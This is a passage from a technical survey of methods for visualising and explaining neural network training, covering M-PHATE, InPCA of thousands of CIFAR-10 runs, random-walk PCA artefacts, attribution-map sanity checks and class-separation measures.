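A point can also represent a single neuron or a whole network, with its position based on its outputs across the dataset. A plot of neurons shows which ones respond to the same classes, and a plot of networks shows whether different training runs pass through the same stages. Neither kind of plot shows which images a network confuses.

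### Units that respond alike

Rauber and colleagues' 2017 article included plots of units as well as plots of examples. M-PHATE, the method that Gigante and colleagues designed for units, adds training time by placing every unit at every epoch in one layout. With 192 units and 300 epochs, their MNIST plot has 57,600 dots. The method works as follows:

1. **Standardise the activations.** For each unit at each epoch, subtract the unit's mean activation over a sample of examples and divide by its standard deviation. This removes the bias, which adds the same amount to every sum. It also removes the unit's overall scale, which the next layer can undo by changing its weights.
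2. **Link units within an epoch.** If two units' standardised activations are a distance d apart, their link has weight exp(−(d/σ)^α). Here σ is the distance from the unit to its k-th nearest neighbour at that epoch, and α sets how sharply the weight falls.
3. **Link each unit to itself at other epochs.** The weight is exp(−d²/ε²), with the same ε for every unit and epoch. A unit that changes abruptly therefore has only weak links to its earlier self.
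4. **Take random walks along the links.** Dividing the links from each dot by their total gives the probability of stepping to each other dot. Raising the matrix of these probabilities, P, to the power t gives the probability of ending at each dot after t steps.
5. **Lay out the dots.** The distance between dots a and b is ‖log Pᵗ(a) − log Pᵗ(b)‖, where Pᵗ(a) is the row of probabilities for walks that start at a. Multidimensional scaling then positions the dots so that the plotted distances match these distances as closely as possible.

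Each dot is one unit at one epoch, and it has links to at most 191 other units at the same epoch and 299 copies of itself at other epochs. Two different units at different epochs have no direct link, but a walk along the links can connect them by moving between units within one epoch and then between epochs for one unit. TimeVis later used the same two kinds of link to connect data examples instead of units.

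After the first step, the squared distance between two units is 2p(1 − r), where p is the number of examples and r is the correlation between the units' activations. M-PHATE therefore places units by their correlation. For example, a unit active only for sandals and one active for everything else carry much the same information, but their r is close to −1, so they are about as far apart as two units can be.

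In the MNIST plot, the dots follow the order of the epochs, with large jumps early in training and smaller ones later. Units that respond most to the same digit gradually cluster, often even when they are in different layers.

Gigante and colleagues compared M-PHATE with t-SNE, Isomap and diffusion maps. They ran each method both on the graph described above and in its ordinary form, which treats all the dots alike. The last column below gives the score expected for randomly placed dots.

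| Measure | M-PHATE | t-SNE, same graph | t-SNE, ordinary | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a unit's 10 nearest units kept, same epoch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Share of a unit's 40 nearest units kept, same epoch | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Share of a unit's 10 nearest epochs kept | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Correlation between dots' speed and change in loss | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0 |

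On the last measure, no other method scored above 0.61. Ordinary t-SNE traces each unit's history very well but barely beats chance at showing which units respond alike. Even M-PHATE misses about three quarters of a unit's ten nearest neighbours, so adjacent dots are only weak evidence that two units are similar. The figures also come from a single small network.

### Forgetting and memorising

Gigante and colleagues then used the plots to study forgetting. They trained networks with two layers of 400 units on five pairs of MNIST digits, one pair after another. The task had three versions, and in the hardest the network had to choose among all ten digits without any indication of which pair the image came from. They used three training methods, one of which replayed some of the earlier images. In the plots of the networks that forgot most, the arrangement of units tended to collapse suddenly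 whenever training moved to a new pair.

To measure this, they grouped the plotted units into clusters before and after each change and calculated how closely the two groupings agreed. They report a strong negative correlation between this agreement and the final loss, but print it as 0.94, without the minus sign. The nine averages in their table give about −0.95. However, the hardest version of the task produced the three highest losses and the three lowest agreements. Among the other six averages, the correlation is only about −0.1, so the plots did little to help predict which of those networks would forget most.

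In a second experiment, Gigante and colleagues compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained a network with three layers of 128 units on MNIST under several conditions, including dropout (switching off random units during training), penalties on large weights or activations, random labels and random pixels. They then added up the variance of the dots at each epoch and compared it with the gap between training and test loss. The dots were least spread out for the networks with the largest gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.98, or −0.95 when the plot used only training images.

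They suggest that a network memorising random labels has to rely on tiny differences between images, so most of its units stay inactive for most images and look alike. This is plausible, but the correlation comes from eight conditions, two of which gave the network nothing general to learn. It would be worth testing the correlation on ordinary networks that differ only slightly in how well they generalise, and measuring the spread directly from the activations, since a plot may not be necessary.

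A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and updates the same units at each step, so each unit has a separate activation for every example, step and epoch. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to these networks as MM-PHATE, which links different units only within the same step of the same epoch, and links each unit to itself at all other steps and epochs. The plot has one dot per unit at each step of each epoch, so 100 units, 100 steps and 100 epochs would give a million dots.

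Xie and colleagues first tested MM-PHATE on artificial systems whose behaviour they knew, such as one that changes from settling at a fixed point to oscillating. They report that the plots recovered the progression of these systems and distinguished two types of change. They then applied the method to networks trained on recordings of brain activity and human movement, and describe phases in which the representations expand and later compress. These phases agreed with other evidence, including results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from the network's units.

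### When a dot is a whole network

To plot a whole network as one dot, a researcher must choose what to record about it. Hinterreiter, Steinparz and colleagues (*Projection Path Explorer*, 2020) call this possibly the most important choice in drawing paths through successive states, because it determines what the distances between dots mean. Their program draws many such paths in one layout, including those of Rubik's cube solutions, chess games and neural network training runs. They argue that many patterns appear only when several paths share a plot, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at one path at a time.

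Weights are a poor basis for comparing networks. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list of weights without changing any prediction, and networks of different designs also have different numbers of weights. Predictions avoid both problems, because every network trained on the same classes gives one probability per class for each of the same images.

Erhan and others (2010) compared the predictions of networks that started from random weights with those of networks first trained on unlabelled images. In their t-SNE plots, the two kinds of network began in different regions and stayed there. This is reasonable evidence that the two groups made different predictions, but a gap in a t-SNE plot can't show how different those predictions were.

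### One path for many networks

The largest study of this kind is by Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained 2,296 networks on CIFAR-10 with different designs, sizes, training algorithms and starting weights, and saved each about 70 times, which gave 151,407 checkpoints. They represented each checkpoint by the probabilities it predicts for 50,000 training images, which makes it a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, nine for each image.

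Their measure of distance is the Bhattacharyya distance. For one image, if two networks give class c the probabilities p_c and q_c, it is

−ln Σ_c √(p_c q_c)

The distance between two networks is the distance between their predictions for each image, averaged over all images. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If a network gives the correct class a probability of p, its distance from the correct label is −½ ln p, which is half the usual training loss. An untrained network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 is therefore −½ ln 0.1 ≈ 1.15 from the correct labels.

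Mao and colleagues chose this distance because, with many images, many other distances come close to their maximum even when the networks are similar. The Hellinger distance, for example, multiplies the images' overlaps Σ_c √(p_c q_c) together instead of averaging their logarithms. If the overlap is 0.99 for every image, the product over 50,000 images is about 10⁻²¹⁸, so two nearly identical networks are almost the maximum distance apart.

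The plotting method, intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), starts from a table D of distances between every pair of checkpoints. It computes W = −LDL/2, where multiplying by L on each side subtracts the average of every row and column. The eigenvectors of W, each multiplied by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates. If D held squared Euclidean distances, this would be PCA.

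Bhattacharyya distances don't behave like ordinary squared distances, so some eigenvalues are negative. Squared differences along the axes with negative eigenvalues are subtracted from the distance instead of added. Two dots that are 3 units apart along an ordinary axis and 3 along a negative one have a distance of 3² − 3² = 0, although they look far apart in the plot. In the CIFAR-10 plot the second axis is negative, and well-trained networks appear more than 4 units from the correct labels although their actual distance is below 0.2. Reading the plot by eye alone can therefore mislead, and Mao and colleagues based their analysis on the full table of distances.

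They score the plot with a quantity called explained stress. If λₖ is the k-th eigenvalue by size, the score for d dimensions is

1 − √(Σ_{k>d} λₖ² / Σ_k λₖ²)

On the CIFAR-10 training images, three dimensions scored 76% and 50 dimensions scored 98%. On the test images, three dimensions scored 63%. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gave 84% for training images. Networks of different designs followed distinguishable paths, but the training algorithm and other settings made little difference. A larger network followed nearly the same path as a smaller one of similar design, but moved along it faster.

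These results cover only training runs that finished. Mao and colleagues started with 3,120 configurations and excluded those that numerical errors stopped.

### What a random walk looks like in the same kind of plot

PCA can also produce a low-dimensional path when there is no underlying structure. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows this for a path made entirely of independent random steps.

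When a random walk takes place in a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between the positions at times s and t is about |s − t| times the average squared length of a step. The PCA picture depends only on the distances between points, so every long walk of this kind gives nearly the same picture. The k-th component holds a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Over a walk of n steps, the position along component k follows the curve cos(πkt/n). Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which could easily be mistaken for a network changing direction during training.

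Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed this with 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. They also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet, randomly projected its weights to 30,000 dimensions, and applied PCA. The paths from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance, as it would in a random walk with a steady drift in one direction. So a smooth curve and a large first component in a plot of one training run are not evidence that training follows a simple path.

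### Does the shared path survive this test?

A single long random walk would score about 92% in three dimensions on the measure that Mao and colleagues use, which is higher than the 76% for their networks. The 92% comes from putting the walk's eigenvalues, which are proportional to 1/k², into their formula. If the 76% had come from one network, we could conclude nothing from it.

The comparison with random walks comes out differently for 2,296 networks, because independent random walks in a space with very many dimensions go off in nearly perpendicular directions, so each needs its own axes. Three dimensions would score less than 0.1% for 2,296 walks from a common starting point. The artefact that makes a single random walk look simple therefore can't make thousands of unrelated paths look the same.

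The weights of these networks behave much like independent walks. When Mao and colleagues applied PCA to the weights of networks that differed only in their starting weights, the share of variance explained by the first few components fell in proportion to the number of starting points. The networks therefore made similar predictions with dissimilar weights.

A weaker objection remains. Successful runs must follow somewhat similar paths because nearly all of them start with almost equal probabilities for every class and finish close to the correct labels. Even runs that moved independently in between would share that overall direction.

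Mao and colleagues compared networks partway through training by matching them on progress. To measure a network's progress, they found the nearest point on the most direct route from uniform predictions to correct labels, and took how far along the route that point was. Within each of two broad groups of designs, networks at equal progress were about 0.1 apart on average, compared with 1.15 between the two ends of the route. Lengths in the plot correspond to square roots of these distances, so the gap is nearly 30% of the length from start to finish. But all the groups were far from the direct route and had left it in similar ways, which can't be explained just by their having the same start and end. Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last.

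The claim that many networks follow similar paths therefore still holds after this test, but the low number of dimensions is less remarkable than it sounds. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) later found in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that linear models trained on the same images trace similar paths. They attribute the simplicity to the data more than to anything special about deep networks.

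Their analysis of linear regression shows how this can happen. Each step of training multiplies the error along a direction in the data by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction. Suppose α is 0.5 and λ is 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in three directions. Ten steps remove 99.9% of the error along the first, 40% along the second and 5% along the third. Models with different starting weights therefore correct the same large patterns first. In images, text and sound, λ falls steeply from one direction to the next, so a few directions account for most of the movement. The number of dimensions also depends on how long training lasts and how widely the starting weights vary.

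The two papers differ on how much the starting point matters. The 2025 paper says the earlier experiments showed that the path is not low-dimensional when networks start very far from the usual initial state. The main text of the 2023 paper reports a much smaller effect on artificial data, where ten dimensions scored 87% for networks that started near uniform predictions and 85% for networks that started from ten different places.

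### A training run as a single number

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, reduced a network to one number per epoch. They trained a small MNIST network with about 50,000 weights, measured the distance between its weights at every pair of epochs, and used multidimensional scaling to place the epochs along a line.

They mainly tested whether this line preserved the network's sensitivity to its starting weights. They changed each starting weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and measured how quickly the original and altered training runs moved apart. If the gap grows in proportion to exp(Λt), Λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value means that tiny differences grow exponentially. They averaged the results over 50 starting points, with five altered copies of each. As the learning rate increased, the exponent calculated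 from the single number changed in much the same way as the one calculated from all the weights. At a learning rate of 10, the gap grew exponentially for about the first 30 epochs.

At low learning rates the number changes smoothly in one direction, but this may be a random-walk artefact, because the first component of a random walk also changes smoothly, following half a cosine wave. The exponential growth is stronger evidence, because the typical gap between two independent random walks grows only with the square root of time. This supports Jiménez-González and colleagues' use of the method to detect when training becomes unstable. The method uses only the weights, so it can't show whether two diverging runs also classify any of the images differently.

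## How do whole-dataset views compare with explanations of single examples?

A plot of a whole dataset can show that a network confuses cats with dogs, but not whether the cause is their ears, their fur or the background. To find the cause, researchers usually start from a single image and look for the pixels that led to its classification, or start from a single unit and look for the input that activates it most. These methods are far better known than whole-dataset plots, and other researchers have tested them more rigorously.

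### Which pixels mattered in one image

An attribution method scores how much each part of one input contributed to the output. The simplest version uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the logit S of a class near an image I₀ by a linear function:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is the rate at which the logit changes with one colour value of one pixel. The saliency map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute rate among the three colour channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.

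A high score means that a small change to the pixel would alter the logit a lot, not necessarily that the logit depends on the pixel overall. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

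Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, usually a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is a half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

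Methods that satisfy completeness can still disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to the first number. The Shapley method, which averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could change from baseline to actual values, attributes half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective.

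The baseline also affects the scores. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because it has the same value as the baseline, however the network uses it. MNIST digits are light strokes on black, so their maps can highlight only the strokes.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network, usually at the last convolutional layer. The output of that layer is a stack of small maps, each showing where in the image one feature occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give map Aᵏ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class's logit y over the map's Z positions, and then combine the maps:

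αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose that for the class "cat", a feature map that responds to whiskers has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to floppy ears has a weight of −0.3. A position with a whisker activation of 4 and no ears scores 2. A position with an ear activation of 5 and no whiskers scores −1.5, which is set to zero. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for each class therefore covers the matching animal. Some earlier pixel-level methods produced nearly the same heatmap for both classes.

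The disadvantage of Grad-CAM is that its maps are coarse. For the classifier VGG-16, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell is 16 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide. The maps look much like those from occlusion, the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) of covering one part of the image at a time and recording how the output changes, but Grad-CAM needs far less computation.

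### What excites one unit

Feature visualisation explains a unit instead of an input. A program keeps the weights fixed, starts from a blank image and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. For the logit S of a class, Simonyan and colleagues look for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term discourages extreme pixel values. The method maximises the logit rather than the softmax probability, since a class's probability can rise just because the other logits fall. The resulting synthetic picture may show several typical parts of an object at once.

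### Comparing the questions

*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) sorts ways of assessing a classifier into three levels: one number for the whole dataset, such as accuracy; results for each class, such as a table of which classes the network mistakes for which; and results for each example. Attribution belongs to the third level. A whole-dataset plot shows every example, but viewers mostly read it at the second level, looking for classes that overlap and then for examples that lie outside their class.

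A researcher can use attribution to follow training by computing a map for each example at every checkpoint, but 2,000 examples and 100 checkpoints make 200,000 maps. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepTracker* that with so many images, units and training steps, it is hard to choose the right ones to compare. A whole-dataset plot needs only 100 frames, one per checkpoint, but the frames are comparable only if the layout is stable.

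| | Attribution | Feature visualisation | Whole-dataset plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | One image | One unit | Every example in a dataset |
| Question | Which pixels affected this output? | Which input excites this unit most? | Which classes does the network confuse, when do they part, and which examples are unusual? |
| Training time | One checkpoint per map | One checkpoint per picture | A sequence of checkpoints |
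| Typical failure | The map traces the object's outline, whatever the network has learned | The picture excites the unit by a different route from real images | The layout invents or hides a gap |
| Check | Randomise the weights, or change the pixels and rerun the network | Compare its activations with those of real images | Plot the untrained network, and find neighbours in the layer itself |

### Tests of attribution maps

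Saliency maps tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Unlike theirs, the winning system had learned from images with the objects' positions marked. However, a map can fall on the object simply because most of the edges are there.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests to rule this out. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a good deal in both tests.

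The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised, as an explanation of the network should. Guided Backprop gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each max(0, z). Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, also barely changed. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

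Integrated gradients had mixed results. After several blocks of an ImageNet classifier were randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring their signs, also stayed similar. When the signs were kept, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The formula multiplies an average gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, so the input's shape stays visible whatever the gradients are, and someone judging the map by eye is partly looking at the original photograph.

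The result for Guided Grad-CAM seems to conflict with an earlier report by Selvaraju and colleagues that its maps helped untrained people pick the better of two networks that made identical predictions. Both findings can be true, because two trained networks can produce maps that differ in ways people notice even if randomising one network's weights hardly changes its map. But the user study can't establish that the maps showed what the networks had learned.

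*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these sanity checks depends on the data. An ordinary photograph often has one main object, so the maps from a random network and a trained one may both highlight it. The paper's tests instead use images that contain two things, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop passes these tests, as plain gradients do, by highlighting whichever one the network was trained to name. On ordinary photographs, its map still barely depends on the weights, so a pass or a failure on one dataset may not hold on another.

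Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer designed so that its output can be traced to image patches. The maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't support a conclusion that strong, because a method that placed its highlights using some arbitrary function of the weights would also pass.

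### What attribution can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method derived from Shapley's, have both properties.

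With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′), where x is the input and x′ is the baseline. For example, two functions might both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 2. The first rises steadily, while the second rises to 3 at x = 1 and then falls back to 1. Both give the feature an attribution of 1, but raising x slightly above 2 increases the first function's output and lowers the second's.

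Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks are flexible enough for such pairs to exist at any example and for any feature, under mild conditions. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether small changes to a feature affect the output. Let specificity be the chance of a correct answer when the feature has no effect, and sensitivity the chance when it has one, each for the least favourable network. Then

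specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does as well as that. Plain gradients escape the theorem and answer the question correctly if the changes are small enough.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and tested the attributions on 20 examples. On image data, all five methods they tried, including plain gradients, did about as well as guessing. But each feature in that experiment was a single pixel, which they varied by up to a tenth of its range. Few people read a saliency map one pixel at a time, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether a map finds the right region, although the theorem does extend to groups of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the question precise and then running the network many times with the feature changed.

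*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete (meaning that it ranks every pair of features) all at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely mostly on the first and another on the second, so a ranking faithful to both models can't be stable. The proof is machine-checked, but it covers decision-tree ensembles and a form of linear regression, so it doesn't show how unstable the saliency maps of image classifiers are. Still, it is a reason to expect that two training runs with different starting weights could produce different maps even if their accuracy is the same.

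### Can feature visualisations mislead?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualisations were unrelated to their normal behaviour. They added a small classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from the synthetic images that appear during feature visualisation with 99.49% accuracy. For example, an altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs but responds to doughnuts in synthetic images, so its visualisation shows a doughnut. Altering every unit in the last layer of the image classifier Inception-V1 in this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

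Sabotaged networks are rare, so they also tested an ordinary one, Inception-V1. If a synthetic picture that activates the "cat" output shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as real cats do. They measured this similarity at each layer on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The score was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a synthetic cat resembled real cats there about as little as photographs of another class did. It rose only in the last third.

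Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic picture may have odd colours and textures. Differences in the middle layers matter more because those layers supposedly respond to parts of objects. They also prove that knowing the inputs where a function is highest and lowest isn't enough to predict its value elsewhere, even for some very simple functions. They recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

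### Would a whole-dataset plot pass?

Adebayo and colleagues say their tests apply to any explanation method, and it is fairly easy to work out how whole-dataset plots would do on them.

A test that randomises every weight amounts to plotting the untrained network. Rauber and colleagues' t-SNE plots would pass this test clearly on house numbers but much less clearly on MNIST, where random weights already gave fairly clean clusters. The plots have the same weakness as attribution maps, because they show structure in the images whatever the network does.

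When a network is trained on shuffled labels, a plot of its training images can look very different from a plot of test images. A network that has memorised 95% of the shuffled labels puts nearly all its training images in the decision region of their assigned label. If the dots are coloured by those labels, a softmax plot shows ten clean groups. The plot represents the network accurately, but it is not evidence of useful learning, because the network has learned nothing it could use on new images. A plot of test images would show the colours thoroughly mixed.

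Plots of hidden layers also fail implementation invariance, which is Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same explanation. If a hidden unit uses max(0, z), multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every output of the network unchanged. But distances in that layer then depend almost entirely on that unit, so a PCA or t-SNE plot will look completely different. Plots of logits or softmax outputs don't have this problem. Standardising each unit first, as M-PHATE does, removes the problem for hidden layers, but it also gives nearly inactive units as much influence as important ones.

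An equivalent of Bilodeau and colleagues' result also holds for whole-dataset views. A projection discards most dimensions, so two networks can have identical plots and still treat some inputs differently. Even the softmax triangle, which loses nothing for three classes, covers only the examples in the dataset and can't show how the network would respond to a changed image.

### Methods in between

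Some methods apply single-example techniques to a whole dataset. An activation atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced in *Activation Atlas* (2019), combines UMAP with feature visualisation. The method runs about a million images through a network and records the activation vector at one position in each image. It lays out these vectors with UMAP, divides the layout into a grid, averages the vectors in each cell, and synthesises an image that matches each average. The resulting map shows pictures instead of dots, which gives the viewer some idea of what a region of the layer responds to. It also has the weaknesses of both methods, because the placement of the pictures depends on UMAP and the pictures may not show how the network processes real images.

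A whole-dataset view can also use attributions instead of activations. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues computed an attribution map for every image in a class and grouped similar maps (*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, 2019). Each group suggests a different way the classifier reaches the same answer. A person can then look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

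A third approach keeps a record of each example through training and doesn't look inside the network at all. Pühringer, Hinterreiter and Streit (2020), in *InstanceFlow*, store the predicted class of every example at every epoch. Bands in their diagram show how many examples move from one predicted class to another between epochs, and a table ranks the examples by three scores:

- **Misclassification** is the share of epochs in which the prediction was wrong.
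- **Variability** is the number of different classes predicted over all epochs, divided by the number of classes.
- **Frequency** is the share of steps between epochs at which the prediction changed.

If a ten-class network labels an image of a car as car, car, truck, truck and truck over five epochs, the image's misclassification score is 3/5, its variability is 2/10 and its frequency is 1/4.

Pühringer and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simple CIFAR-10 network that often mistook cars for trucks. Sorting the images by high misclassification and low variability brought up a set of old, bulky cars. The network had classified them correctly in early epochs, then switched them to "truck" one after another. It misclassified many modern cars at first, then classified them correctly. Pühringer and colleagues suggest that the network gradually came to rely on features of modern cars. This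 is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it, for instance by adding more old cars to the training set. The diagram becomes cluttered with more than about 100 selected examples or 15 classes.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020), by Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, records the probability the network gives the labelled class at each epoch and plots every example by the mean and standard deviation of that probability. Examples with a low mean and a small spread are hard to learn, and many turn out to have the wrong label. Both axes have a fixed meaning, so the plot avoids the layout problems of t-SNE. However, it doesn't show the order of events. An example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 appears at the same point as one with 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, although the network forgot the first and learned the second. The old cars and the modern ones could therefore be hard to tell apart.

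Feature visualisation can also show how a network changes during training. *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale* describes a faster way to synthesise images, which produced over a million for the hidden units of a convolutional network as it trained. The network learned with SimCLR, which needs no labels and teaches a network to represent two altered copies of a picture similarly. When the alterations included random colour changes, the images for the later layers kept growing more varied throughout training. Without the colour changes, the images for the early layers became more varied and the later layers developed less. These trends may not reflect changes in how the network handles photographs, because Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic images take an unusual route through a trained network. Their similarity test would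 be worth repeating at several points in training.

### A shortcut in one class

Lapuschkin and colleagues' best-known case shows what each kind of method contributes. They examined an older type of image classifier, not a deep network, that recognised horses well. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag in a bottom corner naming the picture's source. When the researchers grouped the attribution maps for horses, the scores were highest on the animal and its rider in some groups, but on the tag in another. When they removed the tag from a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

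Test accuracy could not have exposed this, because the test photographs had the same tags. If a neural network had learned the same shortcut, a plot of its softmax outputs would show the tagged horses at the horse corner with the others, and the class would look well separated. Animating the plot over epochs might help. A tag that always looks the same is probably easier to learn than a horse, so the tagged photographs, about a fifth of the class, might reach the corner early. A plot of a hidden layer might show them as a separate cluster. With thumbnails instead of dots, a researcher would probably notice the tag.

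A cluster of tagged photographs would not prove that the network used the tag. Photographs from one source may also share a style, a type of camera or a kind of event, and any of these could explain the cluster. An attribution map for a tagged photograph narrows down the explanation by highlighting the corner of the image, where the tag is.

Someone who had only attribution maps would instead have difficulty choosing the right photographs. If a fifth of the horses have tags, ten photographs picked at random will include no tagged horses about 11% of the time, and five will include none about a third of the time. If the shortcut affected only 1% of the class, ten random maps would include no example of it 90% of the time. A cluster in a plot, or a group of examples that the network learned unusually early, is a much better starting point.

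Yang and colleagues, who built DeepVisualInsight, describe the two kinds of method as complementary. They suggest using the plot for an overview of the classes and the distribution of examples, and then using any attribution technique to inspect single examples. This advice is sensible, though their paper doesn't test it. Lapuschkin and colleagues' work suggests that the opposite order can also succeed, where one first makes an attribution map for every image and then looks for groups among the maps.

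Whether to start with the whole-dataset plot or with attribution maps depends on the shortcut. If every horse photograph had a tag, the plot would show an ordinary tight cluster, while the first attribution map might reveal that the network relied on the tag. The plot is more useful when the shortcut is a property of the image rather than a region of it, such as the light or dark backgrounds that split each digit in Rauber and colleagues' house-number plots. An attribution map for an image with either background would probably highlight the digit, as expected, and would not show that the network treated the two kinds of image differently.

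In both the horse and the house-number cases, the researchers answered the question by changing the images. The same test is easy to run on a whole dataset when the change is adding a tag. A researcher can paste the tag onto 1,000 photographs of things other than horses, run the network again and count how many it now classifies as horses. A softmax plot of those photographs before and after the change would show which classes moved towards the horse corner and how far.

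## How is class separation measured without a plot?

To tell whether two classes moved further apart between epochs 20 and 40, a researcher needs a number calculated directly from the layer's activations. A t-SNE plot can hide a change in how tightly a class clusters, and a linear projection can hide a gap between classes. However, each measure defines "apart" differently, and some indicate well-separated classes even in pure noise.

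### Scatter within classes and between them

The most common measures start from two matrices. The within-class scatter W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all examples, where h is an example's representation and μ_c is the mean of its class. The between-class scatter B is the average of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ over the classes, where μ is the overall mean.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) combines W and B into the trace ratio, Tr(WB⁺). Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B, which inverts B in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others. B usually has no ordinary inverse, because ten class means can differ in at most nine directions and a layer may have hundreds of dimensions.

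Suppose two equally common classes in the plane have means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each has a variance of 0.25 along both axes. The within-class covariance W has 0.25 in both diagonal entries. The between-class covariance B and its pseudoinverse B⁺ both have a single 1 in the top left corner, so the trace ratio, tr(WB⁺), is 0.25. Moving the means to (2, 0) and (−2, 0) raises the entry in B to 4 and lowers the ratio to 0.0625. A lower ratio means better separation. Doubling every coordinate multiplies both W and B by four and leaves the ratio unchanged. Papyan and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, which would turn 0.25 into 0.125.

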